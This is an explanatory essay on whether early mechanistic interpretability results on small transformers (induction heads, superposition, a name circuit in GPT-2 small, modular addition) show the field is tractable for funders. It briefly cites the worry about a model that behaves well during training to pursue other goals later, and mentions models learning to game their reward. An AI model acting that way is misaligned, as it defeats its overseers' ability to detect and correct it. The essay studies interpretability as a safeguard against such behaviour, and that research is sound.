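# Early mechanistic interpretability results on small transformers as evidence of tractability

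## What was claimed, and the background needed to judge it

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by identifying the algorithms its weights and activations carry out. Weights are the numbers set during training, and activations are the numbers the network computes from them for a particular input. Programmers don't write these algorithms. Instead, training adjusts millions or billions of weights until the network produces the right outputs, and the algorithms it has learned are encoded in those weights. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the task to reverse-engineering a complicated compiled program into readable source code.

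Between December 2021 and January 2023, researchers made some progress in reverse-engineering small models. They explained how small transformers (the design behind current language models) continue a repeated pattern, how a toy network can store more than it seems to have room for, how the language model GPT-2 small picks the right name to end a sentence, and how a one-layer network adds numbers the way a clock adds hours. Many people who worried about the risks of AI read these four results as a sign that reverse-engineering neural networks is possible and might make AI safer. Funders had to decide whether the results justified paying for interpretability research or showed only that people can decipher small models.

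The researchers differed a good deal in how much they claimed. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote that they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm their addition network learned. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, took their work on GPT-2 small as evidence that a mechanistic understanding of large models is feasible. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, said their ultimate goal was to reverse-engineer frontier models, but called their own case about large models circumstantial. The 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues offered only "very preliminary steps".

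### How a transformer computes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At every position, it gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well that token fits as the next one. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results turns them into probabilities. The difference between two logits therefore determines the ratio of their probabilities, so a token whose logit is 3 higher than another's is about twenty times as probable. Loss measures how bad the model's predictions are. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, which is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Training lowers the average loss over a large amount of text. After training, researchers also use loss to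 measure how much worse a model gets when they alter it.

For each token position, a transformer keeps a vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token, each layer reads from it and adds to it, and a matrix converts the final vector into logits. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. It may have hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Because the layers only add to the stream, the final vector is the sum of everything the components wrote. This makes it possible to work out how much each component contributed to a given logit, although a rescaling step called layer normalisation complicates this a little. A transformer with no layers can predict the next token only from the present one, so it learns things like "Obama" after "Barack".

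Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one. What a head adds to the stream at position *i* is

h(x)ᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_O W_V xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the residual stream at position *j*, and Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention, between 0 and 1, that position *i* gives to position *j*. The matrix W_V picks out part of the vector at *j*, and W_O writes it into the stream at *i*. W_Q and W_K produce the attention shares by scoring position *i* against each position up to and including *i*. So W_Q and W_K determine where a head reads from, while W_V and W_O determine what it copies. A researcher can study the two pairs separately, and much of the 2021 framework depends on that separation.

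The remaining part of a layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token position separately through a set of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function, the simplest being the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The neuron then adds multiples of the result back to the stream. Elhage and colleagues reported much less success with MLPs and left them out of most of their 2021 analysis, an omission they called a major weakness. They studied attention-only transformers with at most two layers, whereas GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers and alternates attention with MLPs. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so the analysis left out a large share of what a real model computes.

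### Features, circuits and how to test them

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, and researchers usually take it to be a direction in the network's activations. The standard example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that encode words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features, so labelling each neuron with one feature is not enough to understand a network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024), a review of the field, gives the example of a neuron that fires for images of both cats and cars. The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly.

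The field has no settled definition of a feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions and commits to none. Bereska and Gavves define features as units that cannot be broken down into simpler independent ones, whether or not they match any human concept. Under this definition, a network could consist of features that make no sense to people, and finding those features would not amount to understanding them.

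A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In earlier work on vision models, the components were features. Wang and colleagues use whole attention heads, which they note are coarser. A circuit of heads can show where information travels without showing exactly what each head computes.

Researchers can test such an account by ablation, which removes a component's contribution to see what depends on it. The crude version sets the component's output to zero, but zero is arbitrary, and later parts of the network may depend on the usual output. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, perhaps for this reason, and instead replaced outputs with their average over a set of reference sentences. This keeps the information that is constant across those sentences and removes what varies, so what the ablation removes depends on the choice of sentences.

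Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. For example, a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers run the model on this sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, then repeat the first run with one head's activation copied in from the second. If the preference for "Mary" over "John" collapses, that head carried information the model needed. Ablation and patching both give causal evidence, which is stronger than observing that a head is active whenever a name appears. The same tools can test a whole circuit. A circuit's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full model's behavior when everything outside it is ablated.

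### What "tractable" means to a funder

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, and its funders compare causes on three counts: importance, neglectedness and tractability. A post on the movement's forum, *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, writes the framework out as three ratios:

- importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
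- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

When scale, tractability and neglectedness are multiplied together, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. In a 2016 talk, Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford University described the tractability term as an elasticity, meaning the proportion of a solution gained from a proportional increase in work. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours asks what fraction of the remaining problem would disappear if direct effort doubled. Its *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* lists answers from 100% to 0.01%, and says that tractability, which it calls "solvability", is typically the hardest factor to score because it requires a forecast.

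Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder in this field, uses a looser, non-numerical standard for tractability. In *Cause Selection*, it asks for "clear ways a funder could contribute to significant progress".

In the forum post's baseline case, doubling the resources spent on a problem solves a tenth of it. If each doubling achieves about as much as the last, a problem ten times less tractable needs ten doublings, or roughly a thousand times the resources, for the same progress. The post argues that most solvable problems are at least that tractable, and that the real outliers tend to be ones like teleportation, where nobody has a plan of attack. A worked example on a small network can show that a plan of attack exists, which may move a cause a long way up a funder's ranking. It provides much less evidence about how much the next doubling will achieve.

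It also matters which problem the percentages refer to. 80,000 Hours warn that narrowly defined problems tend to score better than broad ones, and that a motivated person can change a score by redrawing the boundary. "Explain a one-layer transformer" and "prevent harm from advanced AI" are about as far apart as two boundaries can be, and "interpretability is tractable" has served for both, and for things in between. It can mean any of three claims:

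- The existence claim: trained networks contain structure that people can find and understand.
- The scaling claim: the work of finding that structure stays affordable as models grow.
- The usefulness claim: the understanding gained makes AI systems safer than cheaper methods would.

A complete explanation of one small network is strong evidence for the existence claim. The scaling claim could still be false if each increase in network size multiplied the labour required, and the usefulness claim could be false if ordinary testing caught the same faults for less money. A grant meant to reduce risk from AI depends on all three claims being at least partly true. The following sections discuss which of these claims each of the four results bears on.

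### The yardstick from 2021

The work on transformers followed earlier work on vision models. In March 2020, researchers at OpenAI published *Zoom In*, the first article in the Circuits series in the online journal Distill. It proposed that neural networks contain meaningful features connected by meaningful circuits, and that both recur across different networks. Its test case was InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. *Curve Circuits* (2021), the most thorough article in the series, reports reading the algorithm for detecting curves off InceptionV1's weights and then building a network by hand to implement it. The hand-made neurons responded to curves of many radii and orientations approximately as InceptionV1's own did.

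Chris Olah, who had helped to lead that work and had since moved to Anthropic, then described what further success would look like. He did so in the topic prompt *Interpretability*, written for Open Philanthropy's request for proposals on AI alignment research and posted by Bergal and Beckstead (2021) on 29 October 2021. That was less than eight weeks before the first of the four results, so nobody could have fitted the standard to them afterwards. It is still an insider's standard, because Olah also co-wrote the papers on induction heads and superposition.

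The prompt divides safety problems into known and unknown ones. Olah argued that testing can catch the known ones and human feedback can plausibly fix them. He was worried about failures nobody had thought to test for, the extreme case being a model that behaves well during training in order to pursue other goals later. Software engineers guard against unforeseen faults by reading the code, and a reverse-engineered network would let auditors do the same. As early evidence, Olah pointed to CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. Researchers had found neurons in it for race, religion, mental health and other protected attributes, including one for Asian culture that raised the probability of the phrase "I feel pressured". They found this problem by looking inside the model, though an easier audit of its outputs might have found it too.

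Olah wanted projects that would map a network's parameters to algorithms people can understand, and preferred a rigorous account of a narrow part of a model to a looser account of the whole. Methods should discover algorithms that nobody anticipated, apply to standard, widely used networks, and have a plausible path to a full mechanistic understanding. They should also reach that understanding given enough human effort, and the effort should not grow exponentially with the size of the model or the computation. That last condition is close to the scaling claim, although a method could satisfy it and still require far more effort than anyone would put in.

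The prompt's aspirational goal was to "fully reverse engineer" one modern network, and Olah gave three ways to tell whether someone had done it:

1. There is a theory of what every neuron or feature does, together with a layer-by-layer proof. Take the theories about one layer as given, and the weights must then produce the features that the theory assigns to the next.
2. There is a theory that explains every parameter. In InceptionV1 the weights from a wheel detector to a car detector should be positive at the bottom of the image and nowhere else, because cars have wheels at the bottom. Ideally the theory would predict such weights before anyone looked at them.
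3. Someone who knows the theory can write the weights by hand, without consulting the original, and get a network that does the same thing.

All three also apply to parts of a network, and Olah judged that the curve circuits had roughly met them. Later work somewhat weakens that judgement. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes a search of the same network with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few features from a large learned set. The search found additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the earlier account. Polysemantic neurons had hidden these detectors from analysis of single neurons, even in the best-understood circuit of its day.

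Olah acknowledged that no one fully understood any non-trivial network. The best understood was InceptionV1, at about 30 per cent of its neurons. The largest circuit anyone had reverse-engineered, the one for curves, had about 50,000 parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion, or 3.5 million times as many. Olah hoped that large-scale regularities would narrow this gap, and had one precedent. Early vision layers contain many rotated or rescaled copies of the same detector, and treating the copies as a family simplifies some circuits as much as fiftyfold. Even if GPT-3 could be simplified by the same factor, it would still be about 70,000 times the size of the curve circuit.

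The text Bergal and Beckstead posted makes clear that understanding one whole network would still fall well short of a general method for networks of any size. Olah wanted to reach that milestone partly because it might make society "much more willing to invest" in the work. So from early on, the existence claim was an argument for funding as well as a scientific hypothesis.

The prompt also listed open problems, among them polysemantic neurons and how language models learn from the text in front of them. Two of the four results took up exactly those. In order of date, the four are:

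- December 2021 and March 2022: Elhage and colleagues described induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, in attention-only transformers with two layers, and Olsson and colleagues then followed such heads through the training of 34 transformers, small and large.
- September 2022: Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in toy networks, the smallest with 5 features in 2 dimensions and a larger one with 80 features in 20.
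- November 2022: Wang and colleagues traced a circuit of 26 attention heads that picks the right name in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each.
- January 2023: Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered addition modulo 113 in a one-layer transformer with a 128-dimensional residual stream, 4 heads and 512 MLP neurons, which works out at a little under 230,000 parameters.

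## Induction heads: a mechanism read from weights and tracked across model sizes

An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If token B followed token A earlier in a text, the head raises the probability of B when A appears again. Elhage and colleagues worked out from the weights of a small transformer how a pair of heads does this. A few months later, Olsson and colleagues tracked the same kind of head in models of up to 13 billion parameters. They argued that it might account for most in-context learning, which is the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets more text. The evidence is much better for the small models, where the researchers could read the algorithm from the weight matrices. For the large models, they mostly had measurements that changed at the same time.

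### What a single layer can compute

Elhage and colleagues began with the smallest possible transformers. A transformer with no layers computes its logits from the current token alone, as W_U W_E t, where t is that token, W_E turns it into a vector, and W_U turns the vector into logits.

Adding one layer of attention heads, without an MLP, leaves the logits as a sum, because each head only adds to the residual stream:

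logitsᵢ = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ · W_U W_Oʰ W_Vʰ W_E tⱼ

The first term is what the model with no layers would compute. Every other term is the effect of one head *h* attending from position *i* to position *j*. The attention shares Aᵢⱼ come from scores, which the model exponentiates and normalises just as it does with logits:

scoreᵢⱼ = (W_E tᵢ)ᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K (W_E tⱼ)

These equations leave out layer normalisation and information about position, which would complicate them.

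Multiplying the matrices turns each head into two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The query-key table, W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E, shows how strongly the head attends from any token to any other. The output-value table, W_U W_O W_V W_E, shows how attending to a token changes the logit of every possible next token. Together, the tables give rules about three tokens, with a possible gap after the first. For example, if "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", the head raises the logit of "mind".

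The tables also explain some odd mistakes. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the query-key table doesn't depend on the next token and the output-value table doesn't depend on the current one. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their one-layer models. The errors are trivial, but safety researchers hoped to trace more serious failures to their causes in the weights in the same way.

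Most heads in the one-layer model used much of their capacity for copying, meaning that attending to a token raised that token's own logit. To detect copying automatically, Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues of the output-value table. A positive eigenvalue means some combination of tokens raises its own logits, and by this measure 10 of the 12 heads were copying. They admitted the test is imperfect, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own logits.

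It is debatable whether this amounts to fully understanding a one-layer model. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single output-value table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding to that of someone who knows how to query a large database. The algorithm is no longer a mystery, but the tables contain far too much for anyone to hold in mind.

### How two heads complete "Mr Durs"

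A one-layer head can copy a name it has seen, but it can't find the token that followed "urs" last time. Its attention score for position *j* depends only on the current token and the token at *j*, and neither carries information about what came before *j*. A second-layer head can find it because it reads the residual stream after the first layer has written to it. It can use the first layer's output in its query, key or value. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition, and induction heads in their two-layer model rely on K-composition.

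Both papers use the opening of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* as an example. The tokeniser splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". Suppose the model has already read "Mr Dursley" and has now reached "Mr Durs" for the second time. Write e(urs) for the vector that encodes "urs", and P for the product W_O W_V of a head in the first layer that always attends to the previous token. The computation then goes like this:

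1. At the earlier "ley", the previous-token head attends one step back and adds P e(urs) to the stream. The stream there now holds e(ley) + P e(urs), so it carries a record of which token came before.
2. At the second "urs", the induction head in layer two computes its query, W_Q e(urs).
3. The induction head also computes a key for every earlier position. At "ley" the key is W_K e(ley) + W_K P e(urs), and only the second part matters for the match.
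4. The score between the two positions therefore contains e(urs)ᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K P e(urs). Training has shaped the matrix W_Qᵀ W_K P so that this number is large when the same token stands on both sides. The head gives most of its attention to "ley", even though "ley" and "urs" are different tokens.
5. The head adds W_O W_V e(ley) to the stream at the second "urs". Multiplying by W_U turns this into logits, and the biggest increase goes to "ley".

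For any text, the important part of the score is

e(tᵢ)ᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K P e(tⱼ₋₁)

which compares the current token with the one *before* each earlier position. If nothing matches, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and does almost nothing. The same steps would have supplied "D" after the second "Mr" and "urs" after the second "D".

The rule also makes predictable mistakes. Olsson and colleagues compared how well a model predicted each token of the Harry Potter passage before and after the model acquired induction heads. It got much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", a phrase that recurs, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter". "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs", so the model now predicted a "D".

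Elhage and colleagues tested their account in two ways. First, they fed the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, which is unlike anything in its training data. The heads still attended to the right places, so they had not simply memorised common phrases. Second, they checked the weights. If the account is right, both the matching matrix in step 4 and the copying matrix in step 5 should have mostly positive eigenvalues, and for every induction head in the model they did. The researchers had picked out these heads for their strong K-composition, which raises a slight worry about circularity, but strong composition gives no reason to expect positive eigenvalues, so the check could have failed.

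They later corrected one part of the analysis. A software bug had hidden some of the connections between heads, and the corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. The five steps above are thus a minimal version of the algorithm, and even a two-layer model with no MLPs used a slightly more elaborate one.

### Following the heads through training

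Reading weights in this way doesn't work once MLPs are involved, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by what they do. On a repeated random sequence, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must raise the attended token's logit (copying). This definition applies to any transformer, but a head can meet it without using the mechanism that Elhage and colleagues found.

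Olsson and colleagues then followed 34 models through training, with one training run for each. Some had one to six layers and only attention, and others had one to six layers with MLPs. The full-scale series ran from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion. They measured in-context learning with a simple score:

in-context learning score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

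averaged over many texts. A more negative score means that the model benefits more from the extra 450 tokens. Early in training the benefit was under 0.15. It then jumped to about 0.4 and stayed there. Since loss is a negative logarithm, 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50 (taking a geometric average).

The score jumped after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, which is 1–2% of the way through for the large models, and induction heads appeared in the same window. The overall training loss curve also had a visible bump there, the only point where it stopped flattening and became steeper. Most new abilities have far too small an effect on the average loss over so much text to be visible. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, had no bump and hardly any jump in the score.

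Things that happen together may have a common cause, so the researchers also tried moving the bump. They altered the architecture so that each head could blend the key at one position with the key at the position before:

kⱼ ← σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

Here α is a number that each head learns, and σ maps it to the range from 0 to 1. The change supplies what the previous-token head normally provides, so if the theory is right, one layer should be enough for the jump to occur. One-layer models with this change did go through the jump, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. This is a good test of the theory because few rival explanations would have predicted the same result.

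Olsson and colleagues' strongest evidence came from ablation. In small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning score disappeared when they removed the induction heads. The result was less clear for small models with MLPs, where the score could also depend on interactions between heads and MLPs. They did not ablate heads in the full-scale models. In a footnote, they point out that the compute needed to ablate every head grows as the number of parameters to the power 1.33, because a larger model has more heads and each test takes longer. A model a thousand times larger would need about ten thousand times as much compute. This growth is much slower than exponential, so it would meet Olah's condition for a scalable method.

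For the 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues instead looked for individual heads that did more than copy. One attended to the matching words when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another was tested on made-up lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. This head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. Both heads also passed the test on random tokens. This suggested a looser rule, in which a head matches tokens similar to A and predicts something similar to B.

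The paper gives six lines of evidence and grades each. The grades below are for the claim that induction heads account for the *majority* of in-context learning.

| Line of evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The heads and in-context learning appear in the same window | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| 2. Changing the architecture shifts both together | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
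| 3. Removing the heads lowers the score | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | No evidence |
| 4. Some of the heads also match abstract patterns | – | – | Plausibility |
| 5. The known mechanism should help, and could generalise | Weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| 6. The measurements look alike in small and large models | – | – | Analogy |
| Strongest evidence overall | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

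The evidence for the weaker claim that induction heads contribute *something* is strong and causal in both kinds of small model, and medium in large ones.

Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence was weaker for large models. They had only 14 or 15 training snapshots for these, compared with 200 for the small ones, so two changes appearing at the same time was weaker evidence of a link. They also suggested a rival explanation, that the bump may be the point at which a model first learns to combine heads across layers. Induction heads would then appear alongside other combinations that small models have no room for, and in a large enough model those others could account for most in-context learning.

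*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reports that after the bump, the score was nearly the same for every model, from two layers up to 13 billion parameters. This should have raised doubts about the score. Larger models gained their advantage very early in the text, more than half of it within the first ten tokens, and the score leaves out that part. A measure that is nearly equal for a tiny model and one thousands of times larger probably misses much of what people find impressive about in-context learning.

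### Copying and few-shot learning

Olsson and colleagues used "in-context learning" to mean that a model's loss falls as it gets further into a long text. Most other researchers use the term for few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives a few examples of a task and the model does the next one. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should answer "Cairo". It can't get that answer by copying, because "Cairo" isn't in the prompt.

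*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which other researchers had discovered after induction heads. The outputs of function-vector heads encode the prompt's task. To identify these heads, researchers shuffle the answers in a prompt so that its examples become useless. They then replace one head's output with its average over intact prompts for the same task and measure how much this restores the correct answer.

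Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy much more than removing induction heads did, and the gap widened with model size. Removing induction heads also reduced accuracy, but the two types overlap somewhat. When the researchers spared the strongest function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters did about as much harm as removing random heads. In the smallest model the two types mattered about equally, so a study of only small models would have missed the difference.

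The order was reversed on the loss difference, the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected it more than removing function-vector heads did, although this gap shrank as models grew. So the earlier ablations were sound, but they tested a narrower ability than "in-context learning" suggests.

The two types of head also seemed to be related. In the Pythia models, which have public snapshots from training, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, but no head had changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjectured that induction heads help models learn the more abstract function-vector mechanism, which would have preserved much of the original account of induction heads.

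Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this idea by training a model with much less incentive for copying. They left a token out of the training loss whenever it completed a pair that had already occurred in the text, which removed 31.7% of positions. The resulting billion-parameter model was 66% less accurate at repeating random sequences than an ordinary one. Only 1 of its 128 heads ever scored above 80% on prefix matching, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Dropping the same number of positions at random had almost no effect on copying.

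The altered model still developed few-shot learning. On 34 tasks that require more than copying, it averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. When the researchers kept the correct answer out of the examples, the altered model averaged 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%. The ordinary model had apparently gotten some of its correct answers by copying them from the prompt.

These accuracies are low, and the main comparison used only one training run per condition, though a pair of larger, 2.8-billion-parameter models showed similar trends. The altered model also kept some ability to copy, so a weak form of induction could still be an intermediate step. The sudden, dramatic change that Olsson and colleagues described does not seem necessary.

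Şahin and colleagues also re-examined the loss difference between tokens 50 and 500. It jumped in the ordinary model, as before, but the jump vanished when they counted only positions that copying could not predict. The bump in training seems to mark the point at which a model learns to exploit repetition, which is extremely common in text.

This helps explain a January 2026 result that appears to support the original claim. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated which training examples contributed most to the formation of induction heads in four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They then retrained the models with changes to at most 10% of the examples. Removing the influential examples delayed the formation of the heads and repeating them sped it up, while changing the same number of random examples had little effect. Each time, in-context learning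 was delayed or sped up along with the heads. This is stronger causal evidence than Olsson and colleagues had, but it too measured in-context learning by the difference in loss between early and late tokens. The findings are compatible if induction heads cause most of the benefit that models get from repeated text, and few-shot learning depends largely on something else.

How much a model relies on its induction heads also depends on how it was built. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares a standard transformer with one that gains layers during training and one that runs the same layers several times. The grown and looped models both relied more on induction heads than the standard one did. In all three, though, removing function-vector heads harmed few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did.

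### Why the heads form when they do

In the study by Chen and colleagues, the most influential examples were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX and XML code or strings of meaningless characters. But no particular example was essential. The heads kept developing even when the researchers ignored 95% of the training examples during the critical window, so the sudden change seems to come from a slow build-up rather than a special batch of data.

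Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, give a mathematical account of how an induction head forms in a very simple transformer, with two layers of one head each and no MLPs. The model sees *N* labeled items and must give the label for one of them. They proved that, under certain assumptions, training can only change the weights along 19 directions, however large the model is. In experiments, only 3 of the 19 mattered, and these correspond to the parts of an induction head. One makes the first layer attend from each label to its item, one makes the second layer find the label whose item matches the one being asked about, and one copies that label to the output.

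The three parts always emerge in reverse order, starting with the output:

- Before either layer has learned where to attend, each returns an average of everything in the context. The average includes the right label, so copying it to the output helps slightly.
- Once the output works, the second layer benefits from finding the right label. It can begin to do so because even an untrained first layer mixes a little of each item into the label that follows it.
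- The first layer then has a strong reason to attend to the item alone, and it learns this quickly.

The time the whole head takes to form grows with the square of the list length *N*, so doubling *N* makes it take about four times as long. The proof assumes zero initial weights, idealised inputs and a separate space for each layer's output instead of a shared stream, none of which is true of language models. Still, in this toy case researchers can derive the algorithm from the training process as well as read it from the finished weights, which is a deeper understanding than Elhage and colleagues had.

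The algorithm may be more flexible than strict copying. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that the same two-layer circuit can blend predictions from longer and shorter matches, much as older statistical language models did when an exact phrase was rare. Strict copying is the extreme case in which the attention scores are very large. The proof constructs suitable weights, so it shows that the circuit can blend predictions this way but leaves open how much trained models do so.

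### One motif in a large model

The recurrence of induction heads across models is the kind of regularity Olah had hoped for, and it is about as well established as anything in the field. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports strong induction heads in all eight of the small open models it tested. The best head in each model put between 87% and 98% of its attention on the token an induction head should attend to, compared with about 1% for a random head. This is good evidence for the existence claim. It also slightly supports the scaling claim, because anyone studying a new transformer knows one thing to look for and how to find it.

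But models that show the same behaviour may use different mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that GPT-2 does induction differently. An early head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and passes on its position, and a later head attends to the position after it. This works in GPT-2 because the model stores positions in the residual stream, which their own models did not. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise describes the mechanism as more complex in larger models with MLPs, though built on the same principle.

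A head that does induction may also do other things. The 13-billion-parameter model had heads that copied random tokens and also matched words across languages, and Olsson and colleagues couldn't reverse-engineer those. Some heads attend where an induction head would but *lower* the logit of the token they find. Olsson and colleagues noticed a few of these in their models with more than 16 layers. These heads also made up 6 of the 10 strongest prefix-matching heads in the model that Şahin and colleagues had discouraged from copying. Even in a small model, the simple induction explanation recovered only 35% of the loss in a later, stricter test.

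Circuit studies have since reached models far larger than 13 billion parameters, but the method that worked well on two-layer models applied only to attention. MLPs hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues estimated that, without understanding MLPs, they could hope to understand well under the remaining third, because so many attention heads interact with MLPs. Induction may involve such an interaction. In the smallest model that *Reading Without a Reader* covers, removing the top induction head cut a score for in-context copying by 1.41, and removing the MLP in the same layer cut it by 2.16. Elhage and colleagues thought the clearest way forward was to find individual neurons that people could interpret, but they had so far found few.

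## Modular addition: a small network reverse-engineered on a controlled task

Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a network that has an MLP, unlike the models in which Elhage and colleagues explained induction, and they could describe what most of its neurons compute. They managed this by choosing a much easier task than predicting text. The network adds two whole numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Their explanation is one of the most complete of any transformer so far. Other researchers have rechecked it many times, which makes it a good test of how far to trust such explanations.

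The input has three tokens (*a*, *b* and an equals sign), and the network gives its answer at the equals sign. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of *a* and *b*. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. They used strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each training step, so weights that don't help lower the loss end up near zero.

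The network soon got all the training sums right and nearly all the test sums wrong, because it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the test sums suddenly climbed to almost 100%. Researchers first reported this kind of delayed jump in 2022 and called it grokking. Larger models also seem to acquire some abilities abruptly, including harmful ones like gaming their reward. Nanda and colleagues wanted to know whether something inside the network changed before the jump.

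### The algorithm, with one sum worked by hand

The network places numbers on a circle, much like the hours on a clock face. For a modulus *P* and a whole number *k*, called the frequency, the number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*P*. The network then computes the answer in four steps:

1. The embedding turns *a* and *b* into cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
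   cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
   sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
3. For each possible answer *c*, the output weights compute
   cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) sin(*wc*)
   which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.
4. The network repeats this at several frequencies and adds up the results to get the logit for *c*.

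The network never has to divide by 113, because a full turn of the circle leaves sines and cosines unchanged.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, which is 2. At frequency 1, each whole number is a seventh of a turn (51.4°) further round, so 5 sits at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. The cosine and sine are −0.223 and −0.975 for 5, and −0.901 and −0.434 for 4. Step 2 gives

cosine of the sum = (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) ≈ −0.222
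sine of the sum = (−0.975)(−0.901) + (−0.223)(−0.434) ≈ 0.975

Apart from rounding, these are the cosine and sine of 102.9°, which is where 2 sits. Steps 3 and 4 then score every possible answer:

| Answer *c* | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
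| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With only frequency 1, the right answer scores 0.38 higher than its neighbours. Adding frequency 2 widens the gap to 1.60. A second frequency matters much more when there are 113 possible answers. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

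### How well the algorithm fits the network

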